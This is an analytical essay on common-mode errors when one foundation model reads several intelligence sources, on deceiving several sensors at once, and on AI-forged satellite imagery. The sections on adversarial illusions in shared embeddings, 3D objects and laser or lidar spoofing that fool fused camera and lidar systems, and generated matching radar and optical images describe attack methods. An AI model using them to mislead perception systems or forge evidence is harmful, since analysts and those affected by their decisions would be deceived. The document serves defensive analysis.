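The radar check on ship positions worked partly because the software looked for ships in each image before it used any broadcasts. An intelligence agency can lose this kind of separation, even when its sources are unrelated, if it processes photographs, intercepted speech and captured documents with one foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. A weakness in the backbone, the part of the model that all the tasks share, could distort every reading in the same way, which would be a common-mode failure. To the analyst, it would look much like circular reporting, although nobody had copied a report.

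### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose three models each read one source, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that 2 per cent of cases contain something that makes all three fail. The joint error rate becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.021,

or about 2.1 per cent, 21 times as high. Each model's own error rate rises only from 10 to 11.8 per cent, so an evaluator who tested the models one at a time would notice little.

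A shared weakness undermines corroboration much as a coordinated deception does. If the weakness produces three false alarms together at 2 per cent of empty sites, three reports of an armoured unit justify only 60 per cent confidence that it is there, rather than the earlier 97 per cent.

For two readers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula:

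joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are independent. If each reader has an error rate of 10 per cent and the correlation is 0.3, both are wrong together 3.7 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, with three or more readers, correlations between pairs are not enough to calculate the joint error rate. Three readers could each err 10 per cent of the time, with no correlation between any two of them, and all three could err together anywhere from 0 to 1 per cent of the time. To find out how often all its readers fail at once, an agency has to count the cases in which they do.

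### Programs written separately that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before foundation models. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

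Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas their individual failure rates imply about 126 such tests if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed. Some of the students had made the same mistake. For example, more than one used an angle to check whether three points lay on a straight line, but overlooked one of the two angles that would show it. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

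Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programmers were students on a class project, that they had tested too little, and that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that the critics had never tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis of independence. The critics could still have been partly right about better methods, but they had no data to support that claim.

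Knight and Leveson claimed only that calculations based on independence could exaggerate the benefits of voting, not that voting was useless, though the dispute sometimes obscured this. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs and found the same pattern. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The table shows how much voting helped in each experiment.

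| Experiment | Programs | Average failures per million tests, one program | Average failures per million tests, vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 700 | 40 |
| NASA-led group | 20 | 6,000 | 200 |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 387 | 131 |

Voting reduced failures in all three experiments, but in Knight and Leveson's it would have reduced them to about one per million if the programs had failed independently. The AI-written programs benefited least from voting. Many of them contained the same geometrical error, and using different AI tools made only a modest difference. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same tests in 65 per cent of pairs from the same tool and 55 per cent of pairs from different tools.

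### Errors that AI models share

These experiments measured mistakes in writing software, whereas an intelligence system needs models that interpret evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different makers and designs.

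Closely related models can make very similar mistakes. A version of Meta's Llama that accepts images and a related text-only version gave the same answer on 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. An agency that used one for photographs and the other for documents might think its two analyses were independent. However, the questions were all text, so the figure reflects shared knowledge and reasoning rather than shared mistakes about images. Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

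Newer studies also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Chen found that 5.2 per cent of mathematics problems were missed by all 67 models, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of AI models. The 5.2 per cent represents only 17 problems, so the size of the excess is uncertain.

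Forecasting is closer to an analyst's work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. For human forecasters the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough.

There is less evidence about models that interpret images. Most of these models pass an encoder's output to a language model, which reasons about it. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) examined why two such models made errors on questions about the colour, material or shape of objects. In an estimated 84 per cent of one model's errors and 70 per cent of the other's, the encoder had captured the necessary evidence but the model had failed to use it. If this holds more widely, photographs and audio with separate encoders would still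 share a large source of error in the language model. The study covered ordinary mistakes by two fairly small models, not deception.

Human readers seem to make partly different mistakes from models. *LAION-C* (2025) measures how much the errors of people and vision models overlap, on a scale where zero means no more than chance and one means identical patterns, and reports values between 0.15 and 0.45. An analyst can therefore catch some of a model's errors by looking at the original photograph, but will repeat them if they read only the model's summary.

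### When one kind of input can imitate another

Some models place pictures, sounds and text in a shared representation. Each type of input has its own encoder, and the encoders are trained to turn matching inputs into similar lists of numbers. For example, a photograph of a dog and a recording of barking get similar lists. A system can then compare a photograph directly with an intercepted conversation.

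*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) showed that an adversary can exploit an encoder that places pictures, sounds and text in one shared representation. The attack changed pictures and sounds too slightly for people to notice, but the encoder placed them next to a text of the attacker's choice. Against two open models, ImageBind and AudioCLIP, the altered inputs misled classification more than 99 per cent of the time. They also misled tools that generated images and text from the representation, although the attack was not designed for those tools.

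The attack is especially damaging to consistency checks. In these models, real photographs match the texts that describe them only loosely, and the altered inputs matched their targets more closely than genuine pairs do. Suppose an adversary alters a picture of an empty field so that its representation matches the words "tanks in a field". A system that compares the picture with a false intercept about tanks could find better agreement than it would with a real photograph of tanks. An unusually close match could serve as a warning, at least until the adversary learned what threshold triggers it.

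Changes that Zhang and colleagues designed on one open model also worked on others, with success rates in image classification of 100 per cent on ImageBind and 90 per cent on AudioCLIP. The researchers succeeded 42 per cent of the time against Amazon's proprietary Titan model after sending it repeated queries, which an adversary could rarely do with a classified system. The adversary must also be able to alter the file, which is easy with a social media post but much harder with a photograph from the agency's own satellite.

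A close match does not always achieve the attacker's aim. In a test on ImageBind reported in *GapAttack* (2026), an altered picture had to make a search rank one particular image first. Moving the picture closer to the target succeeded at most 63 per cent of the time. The paper's more elaborate method did better at only three of nine levels of closeness, because the result also depends on what else is in the collection.

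Other types of input are vulnerable too. In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested three shared models on six types of input. After changes of less than 1 per cent of each value's range, one model, UniBind, lost 95 per cent of its accuracy on images, 89 per cent on sounds and all of it on three-dimensional point clouds. But the researchers attacked each type separately, so their results do not show that a change to one source would spoil the reading of another.

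A single altered picture can, however, mislead several tools that share a backbone. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes one change that disrupts classification, captioning, image search and depth estimation. An agency might use one tool to count vehicles, another to describe the scene and a third to measure distances. If all three share the backbone, one altered photograph could give the analyst three consistent false findings. Tests with blurred or compressed images would not reveal this risk. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), tools built on the DINOv2 backbone coped well with such changes but not with deliberate attacks.

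### Satellite models that read radar and photographs

Some satellite-analysis models already combine radar and optical images, the two sources in the armoured-unit example. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes one such model, Clay, which was trained on 70 million samples and reads both kinds of image through one encoder. Clay receives details of the sensor with each image and learns to represent a place in a similar way whichever sensor observed it. This helps it apply what it learned from one sensor to another, but it could also suppress the differences between sensors that would expose a dummy tank. There appears to be no published test of whether it does.

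Maps made by different organisations can also share a source of error. Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations supplies a ready-made representation of the whole planet in squares ten metres across. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) calls it a universal feature space for mapping. An error in that representation could enter every map built on it.

Attacks on satellite models can also carry over from one design to another. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) adds simulated fog to images so that models misclassify the scene. The attack succeeded up to 84 per cent of the time against models that had not been used to design it, and it still worked after image compression. It exploits broad patterns that many designs rely on, so using a second model may not help much. But the experiment altered existing optical images. An adversary cannot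 produce real fog on demand, and radar passes through fog, so the adversary would need another way to alter the radar reading. A shared encoder gives two sensors the same weakness, but an adversary still has to get a suitable signal through each sensor.

### The case for a shared model

A shared model may still be the better choice if it reads every source more accurately. In a trial of land-cover mapping in Indonesia, the broadly trained model Clay scored 0.48 on a measure of overlap with the true map, compared with 0.41 for a conventional network. Broad training helped less with Prithvi, a satellite model from NASA and IBM, improving flood detection by 0.6 percentage points and the mapping of burnt land by 1.4.

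When two models check the same claim, their accuracy can matter more than the independence of their errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models accepted the same false claim, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one kind of classifier, and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.

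How often two readers are both wrong depends on their individual error rates as well as the correlation between their errors. Two readers that each err 10 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.26, are both wrong 3.3 per cent of the time. With a higher correlation of 0.36, the figure is still 3.3 per cent if each reader errs 8 per cent of the time. Adding weaker models can even reduce accuracy. On the questions about Colombian law, a vote of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

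But these averages describe ordinary questions, not ones chosen by a deceiver. If a shared model misreads 8 per cent of scenes and an adversary learns which ones, it may misread nearly every scene the adversary prepares. With separate models, the adversary has to find a scene that fools all of them. The results on transferred attacks suggest that this is often possible, but that it takes more work and fails more often than fooling one shared model.

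Using models with different designs and training restores only part of the independence. In Kim and colleagues' larger data set, when two models of average accuracy were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 40 per cent of the time if they had different makers and designs, and about 54 per cent if they shared both. By chance, the figure would be 13 per cent.

Adding layers for each type of input takes fewer resources. Liao and colleagues left the shared encoders unchanged and trained small additional layers to resist attacks, which raised accuracy under attack by up to 47 percentage points. The layers made each reading harder to corrupt, but the researchers did not measure whether the remaining errors were independent. Strengthening the backbone could protect every tool that uses it, because adapted models can inherit a backbone's robustness as well as its weaknesses, according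 to *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025).

### What US agencies have disclosed

Public accounts show that US agencies are adopting commercial AI quickly, but they don't show which model reads which source. In a June 2026 memo, President Trump told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). Later that month, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). Several parts of the agency therefore had access to the same commercial model, though this does not show that they used it to interpret intelligence.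 The episode also points to a simpler common-mode failure, in which several pipelines that depend on one supplier all stop at once.

DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that by August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, but connects this with the agency's role in a government programme to test them. Croxton reported that Maven replaced several older military systems. This is evidence of a shared platform rather than a shared model, because one platform can run many models. It is therefore not publicly known whether agencies' sources pass through the same backbone model.

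### How an agency could measure joint errors

An agency could test whether its own sources stay independent by using a few hundred deceptions where it knows the truth. During exercises, its forces could set up decoys, imitate radio traffic and plant documents. The agency would run each source through the pipeline its analysts actually use, score every reading separately and count the cases in which all the readings were wrong. With 500 deceptive cases and three readers that each err 10 per cent of the time, all three would be wrong in about half a case on average if their errors were independent, but in about ten cases if a shared cause made them fail together 2 per cent of the time.

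A high count would not by itself prove that the shared model was at fault, because a good decoy can also fool unrelated models. The agency should therefore run the same cases through separate models of similar accuracy and compare the counts. It should also alter one source at a time and check whether the readings of the other sources change. It should design some of the deceptions to target the shared backbone, since an adversary would look for weaknesses there.

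Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check for everyday data, where nobody yet knows the truth. The agency would ask each of two readers whether a unit is at the site and, separately, whether the site has no unit. A reader that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them, so if both readers do this, they share an error. The check revealed 30 to 78 per cent of shared errors in the models' text answers. It would probably do worse against a good deception, because a model that mistakes dummies for tanks can answer both questions consistently.

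The agency could use the exercise results to decide how much weight to give matching reports. If the rate at which all the readers fail together is close to the product of their separate error rates, analysts can treat the readings as independent. If it is close to the most accurate reader's own error rate, three matching reports deserve little more weight than one.

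## How hard is it to deceive several physical sensors at once?

Reading each source with a separate AI model helps only if no single adversary controls what all the sources report. The best-known attempt at such control is Operation Fortitude, the Allied deception that covered the Normandy landings of June 1944. Its southern half aimed to persuade the German High Command that the main invasion would come at the Pas de Calais, the shortest crossing from England, and that any landing in Normandy was a diversion. Its northern half feigned a threat to Norway.

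### Which channels the Germans observed

The planners built the southern story around the First United States Army Group, a headquarters that existed mostly on paper. They placed it in south-east England, gave it a mixture of real and invented units, and put George Patton in command because the Germans rated him highly. Double agents reported its units and insignia. In April 1944, a small team of radio operators began to imitate the traffic of the whole army group. Dummy landing craft lay in eastern and south-eastern harbours, with lights at night to suggest activity. English Heritage's *D-Day’s Bodyguard* lists their materials as scaffolding tube, wood, canvas and empty 40-gallon barrels. The Allies also bombed targets around Calais and leaked hints through diplomats until they judged that channel too unreliable.

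The agents' reports certainly reached the Germans. Britain controlled the German agents on its territory. The most trusted of them, Juan Pujol, code-named Garbo, sent reports from 27 invented sub-agents. The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations* describes his network as most influential just before and after D-Day. Intercepted German messages showed the planners which reports the Germans believed.

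There is much less evidence that the other channels mattered. German aircraft rarely got through to photograph England. In May, however, Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, based an estimate of Allied strength partly on observed landing craft. David Strangeways, who rewrote the plan for General Montgomery, thought large displays of dummy vehicles would be wasted effort. *Fortitude South* describes the dummy tanks, oil depots and landing craft more favourably, but reports that German pilots recognised and avoided virtually all the fake airfields. In the north, the Germans may not have heard the false radio traffic, because their interception units in Norway had moved to Finland to work against the Soviet army.

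Fortitude is weaker evidence about deceiving many sensors than its reputation suggests, because the Germans had few working sensors over England and Britain already controlled the source the Germans relied on most.

Agreement between controlled sources still strengthened the false belief. British intelligence had Garbo report in late April that two American divisions had moved to the Dover area, and a few days later had Roman Czerniawski, a Polish officer code-named Brutus, report the same thing. Both divisions were still much further west, but the Germans took the second report as confirmation of the first. Jones's Lemma predicts this effect when a deceiver controls most of the channels. By May the Germans counted 79 divisions in Britain, when there were only 52.

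A source outside the deceiver's control can also support a lie by accident. Two days after the landings, Garbo sent a message arguing that Normandy was a diversion. Karl-Heinz Kraemer, a German agent in Stockholm whom Britain did not control, had reached the same conclusion. Hitler received Garbo's message on 9 June and halted an armoured division's move to Normandy the next morning. The timing suggests the reports influenced him, but he had already expected the main attack to cross the Strait of Dover before the landings.

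Research for the CIA suggests that such expectations matter. In a set of 232 military engagements, 131 involved deception. Surprise followed in 106 of the 110 cases (96 per cent) where the deception fitted the victim's expectations, and in 17 of the 21 (81 per cent) where it did not. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often deception works, because the engagements were not a random sample and historians are more likely to record a successful surprise than a deception that nobody noticed. The difference between the percentages may be more reliable, but it is based on only eight failures, four in each group. Fortitude reinforced what the Germans already expected, so its success can't show how much the number of channels contributed.

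### How one object can deceive several sensors

Fortitude's planners had to falsify each channel separately. Someone who deceives machines with a physical object may not need to, because several sensors can measure the same object. The object's shape, S, and its surface material, M, determine both the camera's image and the lidar's points:

image = f(S, M)
laser points = g(S, M).

Changing the object's shape alters both readings. If D is a fused model's confidence that the object is there, an attacker can search for a shape that minimizes D(f(S, M), g(S, M)) while still looking like something ordinary, such as a traffic cone.

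A consistency check may find nothing wrong, because the camera and the lidar both measure the object correctly and agree about its position and shape. The error occurs when the model interprets the readings.

In an early demonstration, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao and colleagues designed 3D-printable objects that a fused camera and lidar system would fail to detect, so that a car might drive into them. They assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the model. According to a review of 48 studies by Khan and colleagues, the tests used driving data from public roads and two simulators, one of them for Baidu's Apollo software.

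Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) also attacked radar in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*. Metal reflects radar strongly, and Khan and colleagues describe objects wrapped in metal foil that interfere with the camera, lidar and radar at the same time and get past checks that rely on redundancy. Zhu and colleagues tested the attack both in simulation and in the real world.

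Each extra sensor reduces the number of objects that can fool them all. Suppose one candidate shape in a hundred fools any given sensor, and the sensors' weaknesses are unrelated. Only one shape in ten thousand would fool two sensors, and one in a million would fool three. These figures overstate the work, because a computer does not try shapes at random, but they show why the difficulty of designing the object could grow much faster than the number of sensors, even though the finished object may cost little more to make.

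A single object that misleads two or three sensors also affects how many false sensors a fusion system must tolerate. A designer who assumes that the attacker must make a separate effort to deceive each sensor will set that number too low.

Satellite cameras and imaging radars could share a weakness, since a dummy tank's shape affects both images. A satellite's predictable orbit would also help the deceiver, because the dummy has to look right from only a limited range of angles. A deceiver may therefore need little extra material to fool several sensors that observe the same object. But the dummy's shape can't produce other signs of a real tank, such as radio messages and fuel deliveries, so the deceiver has to fake those separately.

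### Attacks that need several signals

Researchers have tested few attacks on several sensors at once. Khan and colleagues found that only seven of the 48 studies they examined attacked fused systems. Three of the seven worked through a single sensor. For example, Hallyburton and colleagues used false lidar points, and Cheng and colleagues used camera patches. The other four, including the studies by Cao and Zhu, attacked two or more sensors together. Only 15 of the 48 studies included any real-world testing.

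Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage of published attacks mainly to the difficulty of the experiments. Researchers need expensive equipment, precise timing and access to manufacturers' fusion software. They also need expertise in signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering, which few groups combine. An attacker would face many of the same obstacles, so the shortage probably reflects how hard the attacks are to carry out. But a government laboratory could overcome obstacles that stop a university, so the shortage does not show that fused systems are safe.

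The review includes a new attack of this kind, which Khan and colleagues tested only in simulation. It is meant to make a car's camera and lidar both detect a pedestrian who isn't there. In a physical version, an infrared laser would project a pattern into the camera while another device added false points to the lidar data, from 10 to 100 metres away. The attacker would need to know roughly how the two sensors are aligned and to synchronise the signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. At 20 metres per second, a car travels a metre in 50 milliseconds, which could be enough to separate the false image from the false points.

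The researchers simulated the attack without building this equipment, inserting photographs of real pedestrians into recorded camera images and adding clusters of laser points at the matching positions. In the scene they present, the model gave the phantom pedestrian a confidence score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car. This shows what could happen if an attacker produced nearly perfect signals. They acknowledge that a camera's infrared filter, the loss of laser power over distance, overexposed pixels and errors in pulse timing could all weaken a physical attack.

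It is also unclear whether the false image had any effect. Khan and colleagues call PointPillars, the model they used, a fusion model, but elsewhere in the review they list it among methods that detect objects from lidar points. If their version used only lidar points, the test merely shows that a realistic cluster of points can fool a lidar detector. They could check by repeating the test with the false points but without the false image.

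### Decoys with several signatures

A battlefield decoy may have to fool several kinds of sensor at once, because armies now combine radio, thermal, acoustic, visual and radar signatures to identify targets. Team FORTITUDE's *Winning the Adaptation Battle* (2026), a white paper on lessons from the war in Ukraine, argues that a single effect was often enough in the past, but that this combination of signatures means deceptive electronic signals are no longer sufficient by themselves. The paper appears on the website of Filtronic, which makes radio-frequency equipment and so has a commercial interest in the subject. But the reasoning is sound, since an inflatable tank with no heat source may look wrong to a thermal camera even if its outline is convincing.

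Some of these signatures are easy to imitate roughly but hard to imitate well. Three metal plates that meet at right angles are enough to produce a strong radar echo, because they reflect the beam back towards its source. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a corner with 30-centimetre edges returns as strong an echo as a metal ball about seven metres across. On a simple radar, that echo could pass for a vehicle. A high-resolution imaging radar would show a real tank as a pattern of reflections from its hull, turret and gun, but a single corner as one bright spot.

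Heat is similar. A heater can imitate a warm engine, but a real tank cools after it parks and warms again in the sun. A drone that returns every few hours could detect a decoy that stays at the same temperature all day. As Jones recommended, a defender can make deception harder by examining each channel in more detail, without adding another sensor.

An extra signature is worth buying only if it raises a decoy's success rate enough to justify its price. Suppose a purely visual decoy costs $5,000, gets one chance to attract a missile, and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Its owner spends an average of $50,000 for each missile drawn. If heat and radar signatures raise the price to $8,000 and the success rate to 20 per cent, the average cost per missile falls from $50,000 to $40,000. If the success rate rises only to 15 per cent, the average cost rises from $50,000 to about $53,000.

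Wartime results are hard to interpret because a strike on a decoy does not prove the attacker was fooled. An army with many cheap drones may attack anything that could be a launcher, while one with a few expensive missiles is more likely to wait for confirmation. A useful comparison would place plain and multi-signature decoys in similar positions and record how often each type drew fire, what weapons the enemy used and how long the decoys survived.

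### What each added channel costs

The expenses differ so much between channels that a simple count of sensors says little about the total.

| Added channel | Main expense | Timing | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double agents | Long preparation and some true information | Reports must fit real events | A source outside the deceiver's control |
| False radio traffic | Operators, scripts and radio silence by real units | Continuous | Photographs of an empty camp |
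| Visual dummies | Materials, crews and repairs | In place before each observation | Close or repeated photographs |
| Heat and radar signatures | Heaters, power and reflectors | Heat must change through the day | Detailed thermal or radar images |
| One object designed to fool several sensors | Design work and knowledge of the model | Little coordination | A sensor or model the designer did not consider |
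| Separate signals to a camera and a lidar | Two devices near the target | Within tens of milliseconds | Misalignment, or a third sensor |

Deceivers sometimes have to give the enemy true information. To preserve Garbo's reputation, the Allies let him warn the Germans of the invasion a few hours before it began, too late for them to move troops. Deception can also require extra military operations. Jones insisted that the Allies attack two radar stations outside the invasion area for every one they attacked inside it, so that the pattern would not reveal Normandy.

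Secrecy is also harder to keep when more people take part. A few case officers can write an agent's reports, but dummy landing craft need builders, transport, guards and maintenance. Fortitude's dummy craft were so light that wind and rain overturned many or drove them ashore, and a photograph of an overturned one would have harmed the deception more than no photograph.

The risk that faked channels contradict each other could rise faster than the number of channels, because n channels form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair had an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing a contradiction, a deception with two channels (one pair) would show no contradiction 95 per cent of the time, one with four channels (six pairs) 74 per cent, and one with six channels (fifteen pairs) 46 per cent.

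The planners of Fortitude ran into this problem. An early version of the plan included two real corps in the supposed Calais attack, although both would soon be fighting in Normandy. Strangeways objected that the Germans would notice. When Patton later appeared in France, the planners had to explain why he was no longer with his imaginary army group. They spread a rumour that he had lost the command after refusing to transfer units to Montgomery. Then an Allied air raid killed his replacement, Lesley McNair, and they had to name another general.

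However, a contradiction between two channels exposes the deceiver only if someone compares them. The Germans had few aerial photographs to compare with their agents' reports, so many of the possible pairs of channels didn't matter. Central control also reduces the risk of a contradiction within each pair. British planners coordinated the agents' stories with the radio traffic, much as a single script in the simulation by Khan and colleagues aligned the false image with the false points. But with central control, one leak from the centre can expose every channel.

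### Does the cost rise faster than the number of channels?

Fortitude and the experiments on cars don't settle this question, because nobody varied the number of channels while holding the target and the standard of success constant. A field trial could do this, with one team building decoys and another trying to identify them among real vehicles using a fixed set of sensors and software. For each number of channels, the first team would look for the cheapest decoy that fooled the second team at least half the time.

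If the cost of deceiving n channels is C = a × nᵇ, it rises in proportion to n when b is 1 and faster when b is higher. Going from two channels to four would double the cost if b is 1 and quadruple it if b is 2. The team should test several combinations of channels for each n, because some channels cost more to deceive than others. A metal dummy already produces some radar echo, while false radio traffic requires transmitters and operators. If the team always added channels in the same order, it could mistake the expense of one channel for an effect of the number of channels.

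The results should also separate the cost of the design from the cost of each copy. A design that costs $1 million adds $100,000 to the price of each decoy if an army builds ten, but only $1,000 if it builds a thousand. Each added sensor channel could therefore raise the cost per decoy steeply in a single operation but much less in mass production. Using more decoys also gives the enemy more chances to capture one and learn how it differs from the real thing. Even in mass production, every physical decoy requires new materials, unlike a copy of a forged photograph or social media post.

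## Does generative AI make matching false evidence cheaper?

Making a false satellite image of a missile base no longer takes much skill. On 30 July 2026, Google added a tool to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a real place and type what they wanted to see there. It withdrew the tool a day later. According to The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch*, the Dutch researcher Henk van Ess used single-sentence prompts to add a nuclear plant to an image of Iran and refugees to an image of a road near the Mexican border, each in seconds. Matt Korda's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) shows a fake Russian missile silo that he placed beside a real one.

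A deceiver must both make the false content and get it into a channel that the analyst trusts. Anyone can post a generated picture on social media, but even a realistic one cannot by itself enter a government satellite's data link. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports a similar limit: Google said that images made with the editor never appeared to other users in the main Google Earth program.

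Suppose four matching forgeries take 40 hours to make by hand and 4 hours with AI. If the deceiver needs one more hour to post them on social media, AI cuts the total time by 88 per cent, from 41 hours to 5. If the deceiver instead needs 500 hours to break into an agency's image archive, AI cuts the total by only 7 per cent, from 540 hours to 504.

### What a matching set has to get right

A deceiver who wants to make it appear that a tank battalion reached a village at 10:30 on a clear March morning might forge a satellite image, a roadside phone video, a recording of the battalion's radio traffic and a written movement order. Each item has to look or sound real, and all four have to be consistent with one another.

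Shadows provide one test of agreement, because the height of the sun determines their length:

shadow length = height of object / tan(sun's elevation).

A 10-metre pole on level ground casts a shadow of about 12 metres when the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, and about 27 metres when it is at 20 degrees. If the shadows in the satellite image match a sun at 40 degrees and those in the video match a sun at 20, the two cannot show the same moment.

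The table summarises how well AI tools handle each requirement, based on recent tests and wartime forgeries.

| What must agree | What could expose a mismatch | Performance of current tools |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain and buildings | Genuine images of the same place | Good if the forger edits a real image, though buildings may change shape; weaker if a model generates a radar image from an optical one |
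| Time and shadows | Different sun heights in the image and the video | Apparently untested across several items |
| Parked vehicles | An older image with the same cars in the same places | Missed in a well-known forgery from 2026 |
| Weather and smoke | Weather records, or smoke that looks wrong from orbit | Smoke often wrong |
| Unit names and dates | Other documents | Probably good in text, but writing inside pictures can be gibberish |
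| Satellite pass times | Published orbits and the operator's archive | A forger can copy a real pass time but cannot change what the satellite recorded |
| Voices | Lip movements, or the wrong language | Errors in some recent videos |

Written documents are probably the easiest false evidence to keep consistent, since a language model can check names, dates and places in a new document against earlier ones. But there appears to be no published test of how long an AI agent can keep a forged military file consistent, or whether it can also make the file agree with pictures and sound.

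### Generating one sensor's view from another's

The satellite evidence is harder to match if the analyst also has radar. *TerraMind* (Jakubik, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can turn an optical satellite image into a radar image, or the reverse. The team built it for mapping and made it freely available. They tested it by scoring the structural similarity of generated images to real ones, where 1 means identical. Optical images generated from radar scored 0.70 to 0.75, but radar images generated from optical ones scored only 0.43 to 0.53. The paper describes the radar images as visually plausible but without strong structural alignment.

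Part of that low score may come from speckle, the grainy noise in radar images, which no model could reproduce exactly. TerraMind might help a deceiver fake a flood but not an armoured unit, because it uses data with 10-metre pixels and a tank would fill about one of them.

*Contrastive Parameter Disentanglement for Multi-modal Remote Sensing Image Generation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that produces an optical, an infrared and a radar image of the same invented scene from one line of text. The researchers trained and ran it on a single consumer graphics card. To give all three images the same layout, the model computes how the parts of the optical image relate to each other and applies that pattern to the other two. The researchers measured realism with a score that compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, where lower is better. On the larger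 of their two data sets, the model scored 26 for optical images, 27 for infrared and 43 for radar, compared with 28, 40 and 50 for the best earlier methods.

Because the score compares whole sets of images, it doesn't show whether a particular radar image is physically consistent with its optical partner. Copying the optical layout could introduce an error, because radar satellites view the ground from the side, which distorts the geometry of the image, as *SOMA-1M* (2026) explains. A radar image might therefore look wrong to an expert if every tall building stands exactly where it does in the photograph. The prompts also describe generic scenes, such as a lake beside fields, whereas a deceiver would usually need an image of a particular village on a particular day.

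Careful forgeries of real places still took manual work in 2026. In *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) altered 30 satellite images at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For the more realistic ones, they chose each object's position by hand and matched its size in metres to its new surroundings. They called their method for pasting in objects "not scalable in its current form". *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger Oak Ridge collection, with 2,410 altered images and 7,500 that AI models generated from scratch. Some of the alterations are just random squares pasted from elsewhere. Neither paper reports how many hours the work took.

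### False images from recent conflicts

Wartime forgers have mostly produced much less than a matching set of false evidence. In the first two weeks of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, *The New York Times* identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026) also found that one video combined old clips from Lebanon and Gaza with fake content.

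In March 2026, the state-linked *Tehran Times* published two satellite images that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced the first to a genuine Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain from February 2025. The second was an AI-altered version in which buildings had changed shape. Chopra adds in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* that a row of cars was in the same position in both images.

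Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed damage there, though not the damage in the forgery. A consistency check that tested only whether the base had been hit would therefore have counted the genuine images as support for the forged one. Hallyburton and colleagues exploited the same weakness when they placed false lidar points behind a real car.

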